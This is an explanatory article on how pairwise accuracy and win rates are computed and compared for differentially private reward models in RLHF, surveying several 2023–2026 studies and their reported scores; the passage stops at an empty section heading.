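# Pairwise accuracy as a test of differentially private reward models

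## What is a private reward model, and how is its pairwise accuracy computed?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. Developers train it on human choices between pairs of responses, so that the responses people tend to prefer get higher rewards, and then use it to improve a language model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A private reward model is trained with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that one record, or one person's data, can change the trained model only slightly.

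Researchers often judge private reward models by their pairwise accuracy. They set aside some of the human choices before training, then have the trained model score both responses in each pair. Pairwise accuracy is the percentage of these pairs in which the response the person preferred gets the higher reward, and random guessing would get 50%.

### From a human choice to a language model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label that records which response someone judged better. The better response is called chosen and the other rejected. In an example from Cho and Sun (2026), *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, a user describes themselves as a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area with early-onset Parkinson's disease, lists their symptoms, and asks how often switching from a named drug to another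 class of drug succeeds. One response describes the switch as a common strategy that brings many patients relief, and the other advises the user to decide with their neurologist.

A developer starts with a language model that already follows instructions, called the reference policy, and trains a reward model on many thousands of such pairs. The developer then uses the reward model to choose new responses or to train the language model to produce them. The resulting language model is called the policy. The developer no longer needs the pairs at this point, but traces of them may remain in the reward model's parameters and in the policy's behaviour.

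The Parkinson's record contains no name, but age, occupation, region and diagnosis together could still identify one person. The label can be sensitive too, even when the prompt is harmless. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, mention investment advisers who reveal their own strategies and appetite for risk by rating a model's recommendations. Attackers have methods for recovering such information. One is the membership inference attack, in which the attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) applied such attacks to preference data and found that language models trained directly on the pairs are more exposed than those trained through a reward model. An ordinary reward model still comes with no privacy guarantee.

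### The Bradley-Terry model and the training loss

To turn choices into numbers, developers need an assumption about how rewards produce preferences. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on ranking by paired comparison:

P(chosen preferred) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The difference in brackets is the margin. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of 2 gives 88%. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every reward does not change the probability, because only the difference matters. A reward of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself. The training data also do not determine how rewards compare across prompts, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt and any constant specific to that prompt cancels.

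Training looks for the parameters under which the recorded choices are most probable. In practice this means minimizing, on average over the pairs, the loss

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

which is 0.13 at a margin of 2, 0.69 at a margin of 0 and 2.13 at a margin of −2. Pairs that the model orders wrongly by a wide margin thus pull hardest on the parameters, and pairs that it already orders correctly by a wide margin hardly pull at all.

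According to Lambert, a reward model is usually a language model with a small linear layer on top, called the head, which converts the model's internal representation of the text into one number. Cho and Sun froze the language model and trained only the head. Their reward is therefore a weighted sum of fixed features, which limits what the model can learn but makes the privacy mathematics much easier.

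### Pairwise accuracy on five pairs

Let mᵢ be the margin on the i-th of n held-out pairs. Then

pairwise accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[mᵢ > 0]

where 1[·] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Here are five invented pairs:

| Pair | Reward of chosen | Reward of rejected | Margin | Bradley-Terry probability | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 85% | correct |
| B | −0.3 | −1.5 | 1.2 | 77% | correct |
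| C | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 52% | correct |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 50% | tie |
| E | −1.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 | 12% | wrong |

The model orders three of the five pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 60%. Pair D, a tie, counts as a miss under this formula. It also counts as a miss under the definition in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which requires the sign of the reward difference to match the sign of the true difference in quality and treats zero as its own sign. A tie in reward therefore never matches a label that always names a winner. If ties earned half a point instead, the accuracy would be 70%. Exact ties are rare when rewards run to many decimal places, but they can be common when a model rates responses on a scale of one to five. A model that gave every response the same reward would score 0% if ties counted as misses and 50% if they earned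 half a point.

The size of a margin doesn't affect accuracy. Pair C, with a margin of 0.1, counts as much as pair A, with 1.7, and pair E would be just as wrong at −0.01 as it is at −2. Accuracy and loss can therefore rank models differently. The average loss over these five pairs is 0.78, worse than the 0.69 of the model that gives every response the same reward.

Guessing gives 50% accuracy only when the reward model chooses between two responses. In *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the model mostly has to pick one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. An accuracy of 60% on that benchmark is therefore a much stronger result than 60% on pairs.

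### What "held-out" rules out

For their language-model experiment, Cho and Sun drew 40,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences assembled by the AI company Anthropic. They trained on 32,000 pairs and tested on the other 8,000. This split prevents a model from scoring well by memorizing the labels of the test pairs, but those pairs may still resemble the training pairs in ways that matter.

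*BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for cheating by AI agents on machine-learning tasks, lists three ways in which test data leak into a model: samples from one source end up on both sides of the split, test samples nearly duplicate training samples, and developers query the same test set repeatedly. All three can happen with preference data. According to Lambert, the labelers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs with the same prompt. If a developer splits these pairs at random, many test pairs will share a prompt with pairs in the training set. Splitting by prompt prevents this. To claim that the model predicts the choices of people whose data it wasn't trained on, the developer would also need to split by person. A developer who trains twenty versions and reports the best test score has used the test set to choose among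 them, even though no version was trained on it.

Overlap can also arise between datasets that different groups made. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that its training pairs shared prompts with RewardBench, the most widely used reward-model benchmark, and that other popular preference datasets did too. Removing the overlapping data cut the set from 80,000 pairs to 77,000, and scores went up after retraining. Overlap therefore doesn't always inflate a result, but it always makes the result harder to interpret. Paraphrases escape the standard check, which according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) is a search for shared runs of words or characters, such as any eight consecutive tokens.

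### Differential privacy and its units

Differential privacy compares two runs of the same procedure, on two datasets D and D′ that differ in one unit of data. Training has to be random for the comparison to make sense, so that each dataset yields a distribution of possible reward models and not just one. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D and D′ and every set S of possible outcomes,

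P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

This means that no outcome can be much more probable with a given unit of data than without it, or with a different unit in its place. The factor e^ε is 1.65 at ε = 0.5, 2.7 at ε = 1 and 7.4 at ε = 2. The term δ allows a small probability of failure. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) recommends a δ below one divided by the number of records; Cho and Sun's choice of 0.00001 meets this for 32,000 training pairs. Together ε and δ form the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger protection. The guarantee holds however skilled the attacker is, even if they know the training procedure, have the finished parameters and control all the other records.

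What it protects depends entirely on what counts as one unit.

Under label-level privacy, D and D′ differ in a single preference label. In *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023) use it because the prompts in their setting come from public collections, and only the labeler's opinion needs protecting. Label-level privacy would not protect the Parkinson's patient, whose secret is in the prompt. Cho and Sun therefore use record-level privacy, where the prompt, both responses and the label may all change in a single record.

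User-level privacy covers everything that one person contributed, which matters because people usually contribute more than one pair. If a procedure protects each label with a privacy budget of ε and one person supplied m labels, the guarantee for that person weakens to mε. Zhang and colleagues use a mixed form that protects all of a user's labels together but treats the texts as public.

An ε is therefore uninformative without its unit. A label-level ε of 1 is a weaker guarantee than a record-level ε of 1, which is weaker than a user-level ε of 1, so two models with the same ε and accuracy may protect very different things.

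### Two ways to add the noise

Randomized response protects labels, and it does so before anyone trains on them. It comes from survey research, where Warner proposed it in 1965 for embarrassing questions. For each pair, a random draw keeps the true label with probability

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and flips it otherwise. The probability of keeping a label is 62% at ε = 0.5, 73% at ε = 1 and 88% at ε = 2. The odds of a kept label against a flipped one are exactly e^ε to 1, which is what the definition permits, and δ is zero. The labeler can do the flipping, so that not even the developer ever sees the true choice; Chowdhury and colleagues call this the local model, as opposed to the central one, in which the developer holds the real labels and adds noise later.

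Because the flipping probability is public, Chowdhury and colleagues could derive a training loss that corrects for it. But the method works poorly when one person provides many labels. If someone with ten labels has a total privacy budget of 1, each label gets a budget of 0.1, and the probability of keeping it unflipped drops to 52.5%. Zhang and colleagues proved that under this scheme their bound on the estimation error grows with the number of labels per person, even though more data should reduce the error.

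Where the text needs protection as well, the standard tool is DP-SGD, differentially private stochastic gradient descent, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in its present form. It leaves the data alone and adds noise to the training. One update of a reward model runs as follows, with a toy example of two parameters and two pairs:

1. Draw a random group of preference pairs from the training set.
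2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each pair separately, that is, the direction in parameter space in which that pair's loss rises fastest. Suppose the two gradients are (3, 4), of length 5, and (0.3, 0.4), of length 0.5.
3. Clip: shrink every gradient longer than a limit C to length C. With C = 1 the first becomes (0.6, 0.8) and the second stays as it is. No pair can now contribute more than C, however unusual it is.
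4. Add up the clipped gradients, here (0.9, 1.2), and add random Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is C times a chosen noise scale. If the draw happens to be (−0.5, 0.7), the sum becomes (0.4, 1.9).
5. Divide by the group size, which gives (0.2, 0.95), and move the parameters a small step in the opposite direction.

Each update uses some of the privacy budget, and an accounting method adds up the total. A better accounting method can prove a much smaller ε for the same training and noise. For 10,000 updates, each on about 1% of the data, with a noise scale of 4 and δ = 0.00001, the best earlier theorem gave ε ≈ 9.34, while the method of Abadi and colleagues gave ε ≈ 1.26.

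Clipping distorts the average gradient when it shortens some gradients and not others. Cho and Sun's frozen language model helps limit this distortion. If the features of any response have length at most L, the gradient for one pair has length at most 2L, so a developer who sets C near 2L will seldom clip anything. The remaining error comes from the noise, which makes the rewards less precise and can reverse the order of two responses with similar rewards.

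### What a private reward model can be used for

After training, anyone can use the private reward model in any way, as often as they like, without weakening the privacy guarantee, as long as they don't use the private data again. This property is called post-processing. It also applies earlier in the pipeline. *Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* (2026) first releases a noisy division of responses into better and worse ones, then builds preference pairs from that release without further privacy loss.

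The condition is easy to overlook in evaluation, because held-out pairs are also somebody's data and the guarantee for the training set does not cover them. *Differentially Private Statistical Inference for Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) warns that results computed from human comparisons may reveal individual preferences even if the comparisons stay unpublished. An exact accuracy on confidential test pairs is such a result. Adding noise can protect these pairs with little effect on the reported accuracy. One pair among 8,000 moves the accuracy by only 0.0125 percentage points, and noise of roughly that size would suffice for a single release at ε = 1. The issue does not arise with a public test set like HH-RLHF.

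There are two main uses. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Left to itself this process could carry the policy a long way from sensible language, so developers subtract a penalty and maximize

average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

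where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from that of the reference policy, and β sets the price of moving. The ideal solution multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(reward/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 1, the better one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1 and 7.4 times as likely at β = 0.5. Nobody can compute the rescaling over all possible texts, hence the need for an algorithm that approximates it. The prompts in this stage must be public, or the private data come back in. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) deals with the case where they are not, and makes the prompt a further unit of protection.

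Best-of-N needs no further training. The reference policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest reward. Cho and Sun illustrate it with a request for a business executive's phone number, where the human label favoured a refusal. The selected response was an invented number when N was 2 or 4, and a refusal when N was 8, 16 or 32. One prompt is weak evidence, but it illustrates that a reward model can only select from the responses the reference policy produces, and a small pool may not contain a good one.

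### Why researchers reach for accuracy

Pairwise accuracy requires two scores per pair, 16,000 in total on Cho and Sun's test set, and it uses existing labels and no policy. A more natural test would be to build a policy with the reward model and ask people whether the responses have improved, but that requires a reinforcement-learning run or a large number of generated responses, and then new human judgements, for every model and every privacy budget compared. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* calls this kind of agreement with preference labels the oldest way of evaluating a reward model, and describes a tool that computes it for any model and any preference dataset with a single command.

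Accuracy also makes sense in principle. Razin and colleagues call it a natural yardstick because a reward model that ranks responses as people do is more likely to push a policy in a direction people want.

Pairwise accuracy can also be computed from scores that don't come from a reward model. Real preference data include no true rewards, so Cho and Sun used the same held-out pairs to test their reward model and rival methods that train a policy directly and never output a reward. For the rivals, they scored each response by the total log-probability the policy assigns to it, and counted a success when the chosen response scored higher. They call the result a "win rate", a term that elsewhere usually refers to people or models comparing freshly generated responses, but here it is pairwise accuracy with log-probability as the score. Log-probabilities also depend on factors such as response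 length, so the two kinds of method are less comparable than the shared test set suggests.

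## What scores have private reward models reached?

Cho and Sun's private reward models ranked 59% to 60% of held-out pairs the same way the human labelers did. Random guessing gets 50%, and two competing private methods in the same experiment got 52% to 53%. Most other private alignment researchers report a "win rate" instead. That term covers several measures, and a win rate of 55% or 60% can mean a clear improvement under one and very little under another.

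### A private head on a frozen Gemma

Cho and Sun built their reward model on Gemma-2B-IT, a small instruction-following model from Google that they also used as their reference policy. The frozen model represents each prompt-response pair as 2,048 numbers, so the head has 2,049 trainable parameters, one weight for each number plus a constant.

They trained these parameters with DP-SGD in two passes over the 32,000 training pairs. With about 64 pairs per update, that makes roughly 1,000 noisy updates. Opacus, an open-source library for private training, calculated how much noise each privacy budget required. Cho and Sun ran everything with three random seeds and report the following averages on the 8,000 test pairs, in percent, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets:

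| Method | Score used to order the pair | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private reward model | reward | 58.93 (0.51) | 59.44 (0.71) | 59.69 (0.62) |
| DP-DPO | log-probability under the policy | 51.86 (1.05) | 51.92 (1.12) | 51.99 (1.20) |
| DP-RLHF | log-probability under the policy | 53.02 (1.21) | 52.85 (1.59) | 52.82 (1.66) |

The reward model's accuracy hardly depends on ε. Raising ε from 0.5 to 2 weakens the privacy guarantee considerably but increases accuracy by 0.76 percentage points, or about 61 of the 8,000 pairs. That is little more than the variation between seeds, and three seeds are weak evidence for such a small trend. Cho and Sun attribute the flat scores to the frozen features.

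Cho and Sun do not report the accuracy of the same head trained without noise, which would be the obvious baseline for these scores. Their main table contains only private methods, and their supplementary results all come from a separate experiment on synthetic data. It is therefore unclear how much private training lowered accuracy. The best score, 59.69%, could be close to the highest a linear head can reach on Gemma's features, or several points below it.

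Some of the settings also affect how the 59% compares with figures from elsewhere. Cho and Sun cut every text to 256 tokens, roughly 200 words. HH-RLHF dialogues often have several turns, and the two texts in a pair usually differ only in the last response. If the cut removes the end of a long dialogue, both texts may become identical, and the model will score them as a tie whatever it has learned. If the cut removes the beginning, the responses remain but the model loses context. Either way, a reward model that reads whole dialogues has an easier task.

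Another such setting is the choice of pairs, which are the first 40,000 in the dataset's training split, according to the list of settings. HH-RLHF contains comparisons of both helpfulness and harmlessness. If the file groups them by kind, the test set over-represents one kind, and the accuracy may not hold for the whole dataset.

Cho and Sun clipped gradients at a length of 1.0 in this experiment. How many gradients this shortened depends on the length of Gemma's feature vectors.

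### How the rival methods got 52%

DP-DPO is Cho and Sun's private version of direct preference optimization (DPO), run with DP-SGD. DPO is a popular method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a reward model. It raises the probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones, relative to the reference policy.

DP-RLHF keeps both stages of the usual procedure and makes them private. Cho and Sun split the training pairs in half, trained a private reward model on one half, and used its margins to train a policy on the other. Each record is in only one half, so each stage can use the full privacy budget, but each stage has only 16,000 training pairs.

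Both methods produce a policy, so their scores in the table depend on the total log-probability of each of the two existing responses. Each total is a sum over tokens, and every token contributes zero or less, so long responses tend to score lower than short ones.

Comparing the log-probabilities of two responses directly can hide what a policy has learned. Suppose the reference policy gives a chosen response of 60 tokens a log-probability of −90 and a rejected response of 20 tokens a log-probability of −35. DPO training raises the first to −85 and lowers the second to −40. Both changes are in the right direction, but −85 is still less than −40, so the pair counts as incorrect.

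The mathematics of DPO supplies a more suitable score. Every policy trained this way corresponds to an implicit reward:

implicit reward = β · (log-probability under the policy − log-probability under the reference policy)

plus a constant that depends only on the prompt and cancels within a pair. In the example, the chosen response gets +5β and the rejected one −5β, so the policy orders the pair correctly. Cho and Sun include this formula in their own account of DPO, and they had already computed the reference log-probabilities for the training pairs. Scoring the test pairs in the same way would have taken one more pass through the reference model. The rivals might still have done badly, since noise can erase what a policy would otherwise learn, but 52% under total log-probability does not establish that they learned almost nothing.

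The table also doesn't include Gemma-2B-IT's score on this measure before any preference training. The private methods improved the model slightly if that score is 50%, but made it worse if it is 54%.

The rival policies also train 50 times as many parameters as the reward head (102,400 versus 2,049). They use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds small trainable matrices, here in the last block of the network. DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter, so with the same clipping limit and noise scale, the policies' noise vector is about seven times as long as the reward head's, but the signal is no stronger. Cho and Sun acknowledge the mismatch but chose to compare each method in what they consider its natural form, with the same base model and privacy budget.

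The result helps show where to use a privacy budget, because a tiny private head recovers some of the preference signal in 32,000 pairs and does so consistently across seeds. It is much less informative about the choice between a reward model and a policy. DP-RLHF includes a private reward model trained on half the pairs, which would have been a closer comparison. Its accuracy would have isolated the benefit of using all the data for the reward, but the table includes only the policy from the second stage.

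### The one prompt with generated answers

Cho and Sun present these percentages as "private alignment performance", although every response in the test existed before they trained anything. In the language-model experiment, they generated text only for the best-of-N example about an executive's phone number. The reward model picked an invented number from the small pools and a refusal from the larger ones.

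In that dialogue, the assistant has already given the executive's home and email addresses when the user asks for a phone number. Cho and Sun used the reward model trained at ε = 1. They sampled half of the candidates at a low temperature, which favours the most probable wording, and half at a higher temperature, which gives more varied answers.

The example doesn't show how much the reward model contributed to the refusals. If most of the 32 candidates were refusals, a random pick would probably have been a refusal too. Counting the refusals in each pool would have resolved this for the one prompt, and picking at random over many prompts would have been a simple control. Cho and Sun describe the example as qualitative and do not present it as a benchmark.

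### Policies compared under a known reward

Cho and Sun measured the quality of policies in a synthetic experiment. They defined the true reward as a weighted sum of seven features and generated preferences from it with the Bradley-Terry model. The set of possible responses was small enough to compute the ideal policy for any reward exactly, without PPO or best-of-N. They could then calculate each learned policy's value, which is its average true reward minus the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

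The strength of the penalty in the paper is 1/η, so η is the inverse of β. A small η keeps the policy close to the reference policy. The suboptimality gap is the value of the best possible policy minus the value of the learned one, so a smaller gap is better.

With 1,000 preference pairs, ε = 1 and η = 0.5, the average gap to the best policy over 30 runs was 0.024 for the policy derived from a private reward model, 0.059 for DP-RLHF and 0.270 for DP-DPO. The reference policy's gap was about 0.056, so the private reward model cut the gap by more than half, DP-RLHF left it roughly unchanged, and DP-DPO made it much larger.

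The ranking depends on η. The table below lists the average change in value compared with the reference policy, again with 1,000 pairs and ε = 1. The number in brackets is the share of runs that ended below the reference policy.

| η | Private reward model | DP-DPO | DP-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.032 (7%) | −0.214 (100%) | −0.003 (47%) |
| 1 | +0.064 (0%) | +0.064 (3%) | +0.034 (13%) |
| 2 | +0.116 (0%) | +0.093 (0%) | +0.066 (10%) |

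At η = 1, the private reward model and DP-DPO performed about the same. With only 100 pairs, the private reward model produced a policy worse than the reference policy in 80% to 97% of runs, depending on η, so adding noise to the reward model does not by itself prevent a poor policy when data are scarce. With the same 100 pairs at η = 2, DP-DPO did clearly better, with a gap of 0.176 compared with 0.323 for the private reward model.

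The size of the advantage at η = 0.5 also depends partly on the clipping limit. Cho and Sun ran the two rival methods with a limit of twice the maximum feature length. In a supplementary test they tried half and double that limit, and both rivals got worse as the limit rose, so the main comparison did not use the best of the three settings for them. Cho and Sun reasonably take this as evidence that a developer cannot fix private policy training by raising the limit, but the results also imply that a lower limit would have narrowed the gap of 0.270.

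The synthetic experiment gives better evidence about policies than the language-model experiment, but its setting is much simpler. The true reward is linear by construction, so the reward model can represent it perfectly, and there are seven features, compared with 2,048 for Gemma. Cho and Sun report policy value but not pairwise accuracy for the synthetic reward models, and the reverse for the Gemma ones, so neither experiment shows how the two measures are related.

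### Win rates against the dataset's answers

Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, also ran DPO with DP-SGD on Anthropic's preference data, with record-level privacy and ε = 1. Their 36% win rate is a more impressive result than the 52% that Cho and Sun's DP-DPO got.

Gao and Yang had the trained policy write a new answer to each test prompt. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then judged whether this answer was better than the response that people had preferred in the dataset. The starting model, Pythia-2.8B, won 12% of these comparisons before training, and the trained policy won 36%. This is a large rise, although the policy would need to win 50% to match the human-preferred responses.

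The 36% belongs to a baseline. Gao and Yang's own method, DPPrefSyn, uses private reward models to build an artificial preference dataset:

1. They convert each prompt and response to a vector with a public embedding model and subtract the vector of the rejected response from that of the chosen one.
2. With a private form of principal component analysis, they reduce the differences to 20 dimensions, and with a private clustering method they sort them into five groups with similar preferences.
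3. They train one linear reward model per group with DP-SGD.
4. For each of many public prompts, a public language model writes five answers. One of the five reward models scores them, and the best and worst become a new preference pair, unless their rewards are too close.

Anyone can then train any policy on the new pairs without further privacy loss. Gao and Yang first trained Pythia-2.8B to imitate the preferred answers, a step known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and then applied DPO. These are the win rates on Anthropic's data, in percent:

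| Training data | Stage | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | No privacy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real pairs, trained with DP-SGD | SFT | 29.77 | 31.10 | 31.53 | 31.98 |
| Real pairs, trained with DP-SGD | SFT + DPO | 35.00 | 36.27 | 37.02 | 38.72 |
| Synthetic pairs from DPPrefSyn | SFT | 54.90 | 55.19 | 55.21 | 55.95 |
| Synthetic pairs from DPPrefSyn | SFT + DPO | 55.08 | 55.96 | 56.48 | 57.53 |

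This table includes a non-private column, which Cho and Sun's lacks. At ε = 0.5, DPPrefSyn scores only about two and a half points lower than the same procedure without noise.

The private reward models account for only part of the lead over training on real data. Most of that lead is already there after SFT, when Pythia has only learned to imitate answers written by LLaMA-7B-chat, a stronger model. DPO, the stage that uses the contrast between better and worse answers, adds 0.2 points at ε = 0.5 and 1.3 points at ε = 2. The reward models also choose which answers Pythia imitates, so they contribute more than the DPO step alone. Gao and Yang report that their method keeps its lead when all methods share the same prompts or the same answer generator.

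The choice of generator can nevertheless outweigh the other factors. On OpenAssistant, a dataset of assistant-style conversations, Gao and Yang trained another model, Qwen-3-4B, on synthetic pairs with ε = 4. It won 87% of contests when a Qwen model had written the candidate answers and 52% when a Llama model had. The privacy budget and reward-model method were the same.

The dataset matters just as much. At ε = 2, DPPrefSyn with Pythia reached win rates of 11% on OpenAssistant, 56% on Anthropic's data and 69% on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with summaries. GPT-4o judged all three. These win rates depend on how good each dataset's own answers are, so a win rate on one dataset is a poor guide to the win rate on another.

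Gao and Yang also ran a membership inference attack on the trained OpenAssistant policies to check how much they leak. They measured the attack's success by AUC, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect detection. The AUC was 70% for Qwen-3-4B trained directly on real pairs at ε = 4, and 51% for the same model trained on synthetic pairs at the same ε. Because ε limits only the worst-case leakage, two methods with the same ε can differ in how much a given attack recovers.

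### Win rates against the starting model

Zhang and colleagues also used TL;DR, but with a different baseline. GPT-4 compared the privately trained policy's summaries with those of the SFT model from which training had started, so a 50% win rate means that preference training did not improve the summaries.

The guarantee covers all the labels of one person, which is demanding when each of 1,800 people contributes 50. The method works on gradients instead of flipping labels. It averages each person's gradients, discards people whose average lies far from the others, and adds noise in proportion to the remaining spread. The reward model was again a frozen language model with a trainable last layer. With Gemma-2-2B as the policy, the win rate was 39% at ε = 3 and 63% at ε = 8.

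At ε = 3, Zhang and colleagues' private preference training produced worse summaries than SFT alone. The other methods in their experiment also stayed below 50% at ε = 3. The improvement at ε = 8 is substantial, but e^8 is almost 3,000, so the formal privacy guarantee is very loose.

For a second task, Zhang and colleagues trained policies to continue film reviews in a positive tone. Instead of using the contest, they scored the results with a separate sentiment classifier, which they treated as the true reward. Because the classifier took no part in training, a policy could not score well merely by exploiting errors in its own reward model. They also plotted the score against the distance from the reference policy, so that a method could not look better just by moving further. This approach works for sentiment, where a good classifier exists, but there is no comparable measure for the mixture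 of helpfulness and harmlessness in HH-RLHF.

Research in this field has used automatic scores of this kind from the start. *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 conference paper by Wu, Inan and colleagues, studied the same two kinds of task, positive reviews and summaries. It applied DP-SGD at every stage, from SFT through the reward model to PPO, and Cho and Sun modelled their DP-RLHF baseline on this approach. For summaries, it reported the average reward and ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference text. An average reward has no natural zero or unit, so it cannot be converted into an accuracy or a win rate.

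### A win rate without a definition

The figures that look most like Cho and Sun's come from Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*. They used the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data, with 38,821 pairs for training and 2,313 for testing, and protected only the labels, using randomized response. They trained a reward model on the randomized labels, this time adjusting the whole language model and not just the head, and used PPO to train a policy based on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

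| Method | Labels kept unflipped | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no preference training | – | 0.538 |
| Private policy, ε = 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.530 |
| Private policy, ε = 0.5 | 62% | 0.554 |
| Private policy, ε = 2 | 88% | 0.607 |
| DPO without privacy | 100% | 0.704 |

At ε = 0.1, nearly half the labels are wrong and the policy does no better than the SFT model. The win rate rises as more labels stay correct, as expected. It is less clear what the win rates measure, because Wu and colleagues don't name a judge or an opponent in their account of the experiments, or give a formula. They describe the win rates as "evaluated on the preference test set", which suggests that the policy ranked existing pairs by log-probability, as in Cho and Sun's baselines. But they also cite the original DPO paper for the measure, and Gao and Yang cite the same paper for comparing generated answers with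 the dataset's preferred ones, so Wu and colleagues may have done that instead.

If the policy ranked existing pairs, the SFT model's 0.538 is a little better than chance and 0.607 is a modest gain. If GPT-4 or a similar judge compared new answers with the dataset's preferred ones, even the SFT model beat the preferred answers more than half the time.

The gap between 0.607 and 0.704 doesn't isolate the effect of privacy under either reading. The higher figure comes from DPO, a different training method, rather than from the same reward model and PPO procedure with unflipped labels. Wu and colleagues suspect that part of the gap comes from their reward estimates, which deliberately subtract a penalty where data are sparse. They don't report their reward model's pairwise accuracy, which would have been the natural figure to compare with Cho and Sun's.

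### Methods that protect only the label

Papers on label-level methods often compare them with DP-SGD at the same ε. This comparison favours the label-level methods, because DP-SGD also protects the prompt and the responses, which requires more noise.

In *PROPS*, Teku reports win rates up to 3 times as high as with DP-SGD and up to 2.5 times as high as with randomized response. The method works in stages, and the policy from one stage helps to label data for the next. No win rate can exceed 100%, so DP-SGD won at most a third of its contests where the factor was 3. The comparison with randomized response is more informative, since PROPS and randomized response protect the same thing.

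Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, use a property of DPO to avoid most of the noise. Reversing a pair's label changes the gradient along only one direction in parameter space, and the text alone determines that direction. Only a single coefficient, ψ, depends on the label, and it lies between 0 and 1 and is large when the policy still favours the rejected response.

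PrivDPO randomizes this coefficient and changes nothing else. With ε = 1 and ψ = 0.3, it uses 0.88 with probability 73% and −1.28 with probability 27%. The negative value pushes the policy the wrong way, but the average is still 0.3, so training moves in the right direction over many pairs. If the label were reversed, the two probabilities would be swapped, so an observer who sees one of the values can learn only a limited amount about the label.

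Jiang and colleagues trained models with up to 32 billion parameters in this way and found that PrivDPO consistently beat other private methods on three alignment benchmarks. PrivDPO never produces a separate reward model, so there is no reward-model accuracy to list. The results are still relevant to Cho and Sun's claim that private policy training is fragile, because when only the label needs protection, a developer can train a large policy privately without clipping any gradients or adding noise to all its parameters.

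### Four similar numbers

Here are four results from these studies that fall between 56% and 63%:

| Study | Protected unit | ε | What the percentage counts | Result | Meaning of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and Sun | one record | 1 | existing pairs that the reward model orders correctly | 59.4% | random guessing |
| Gao and Yang | one record | 1 | new answers that GPT-4o prefers to the dataset's chosen response | 56.0% | as good as the chosen responses |
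| Zhang and colleagues | all labels from one person | 8 | new summaries that GPT-4 prefers to the SFT model's | 63% | no gain from preference training |
| Wu and colleagues (2025) | one label | 2 | not defined | 60.7% | depends on the definition |

The scores in the first two rows can't be compared directly, even though the data source, the protected unit and ε all match. The 59.4% is the share of pairs that a reward model orders correctly, while the 56.0% is the share of contests that a policy wins.

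Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons across studies. Cho and Sun's three reward-model accuracies come from settings that differ only in ε, as do the figures in each row of Gao and Yang's results. The DP-DPO and DP-RLHF scores in Cho and Sun's table also use the same measure, but they differ by about one point and have standard deviations of more than one point, so they give little evidence that either method is better.

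To compare Cho and Sun's 59% with another reward model's score, a developer would need that model's accuracy on the same 8,000 pairs, cut to the same length. A model with the same 2,049 parameters, trained on the same data without the noise, would be the most useful comparison and the easiest to produce.

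## What counts as a good score?

On HH-RLHF, 59% is slightly better than always picking the longer response, and 7 to 11 points below ordinary reward models. Cho and Sun don't report either comparison for their own 8,000 test pairs, so the other figures here come from different samples of the same dataset:

| Scoring rule | Test pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability under a language model | 1,000 helpfulness pairs | 45.5–46.7% |
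| Log-probability per token | 1,000 helpfulness pairs | 49.5–52.9% |
| Random guessing | any | 50% |
| Longer response wins | about 5,000 pairs | 56–58% |
| Private reward model, ε = 1 | 8,000 pairs | 59.4% |
| Ordinary reward model, Gemma2-9B | about 5,000 pairs | 66.4% |
| Ordinary reward model, Qwen2.5-7B | about 5,000 pairs | 70.1% |

The log-probability scores are from *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024). The length rule and the ordinary reward models are from *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025).

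### Scores that need no preference training

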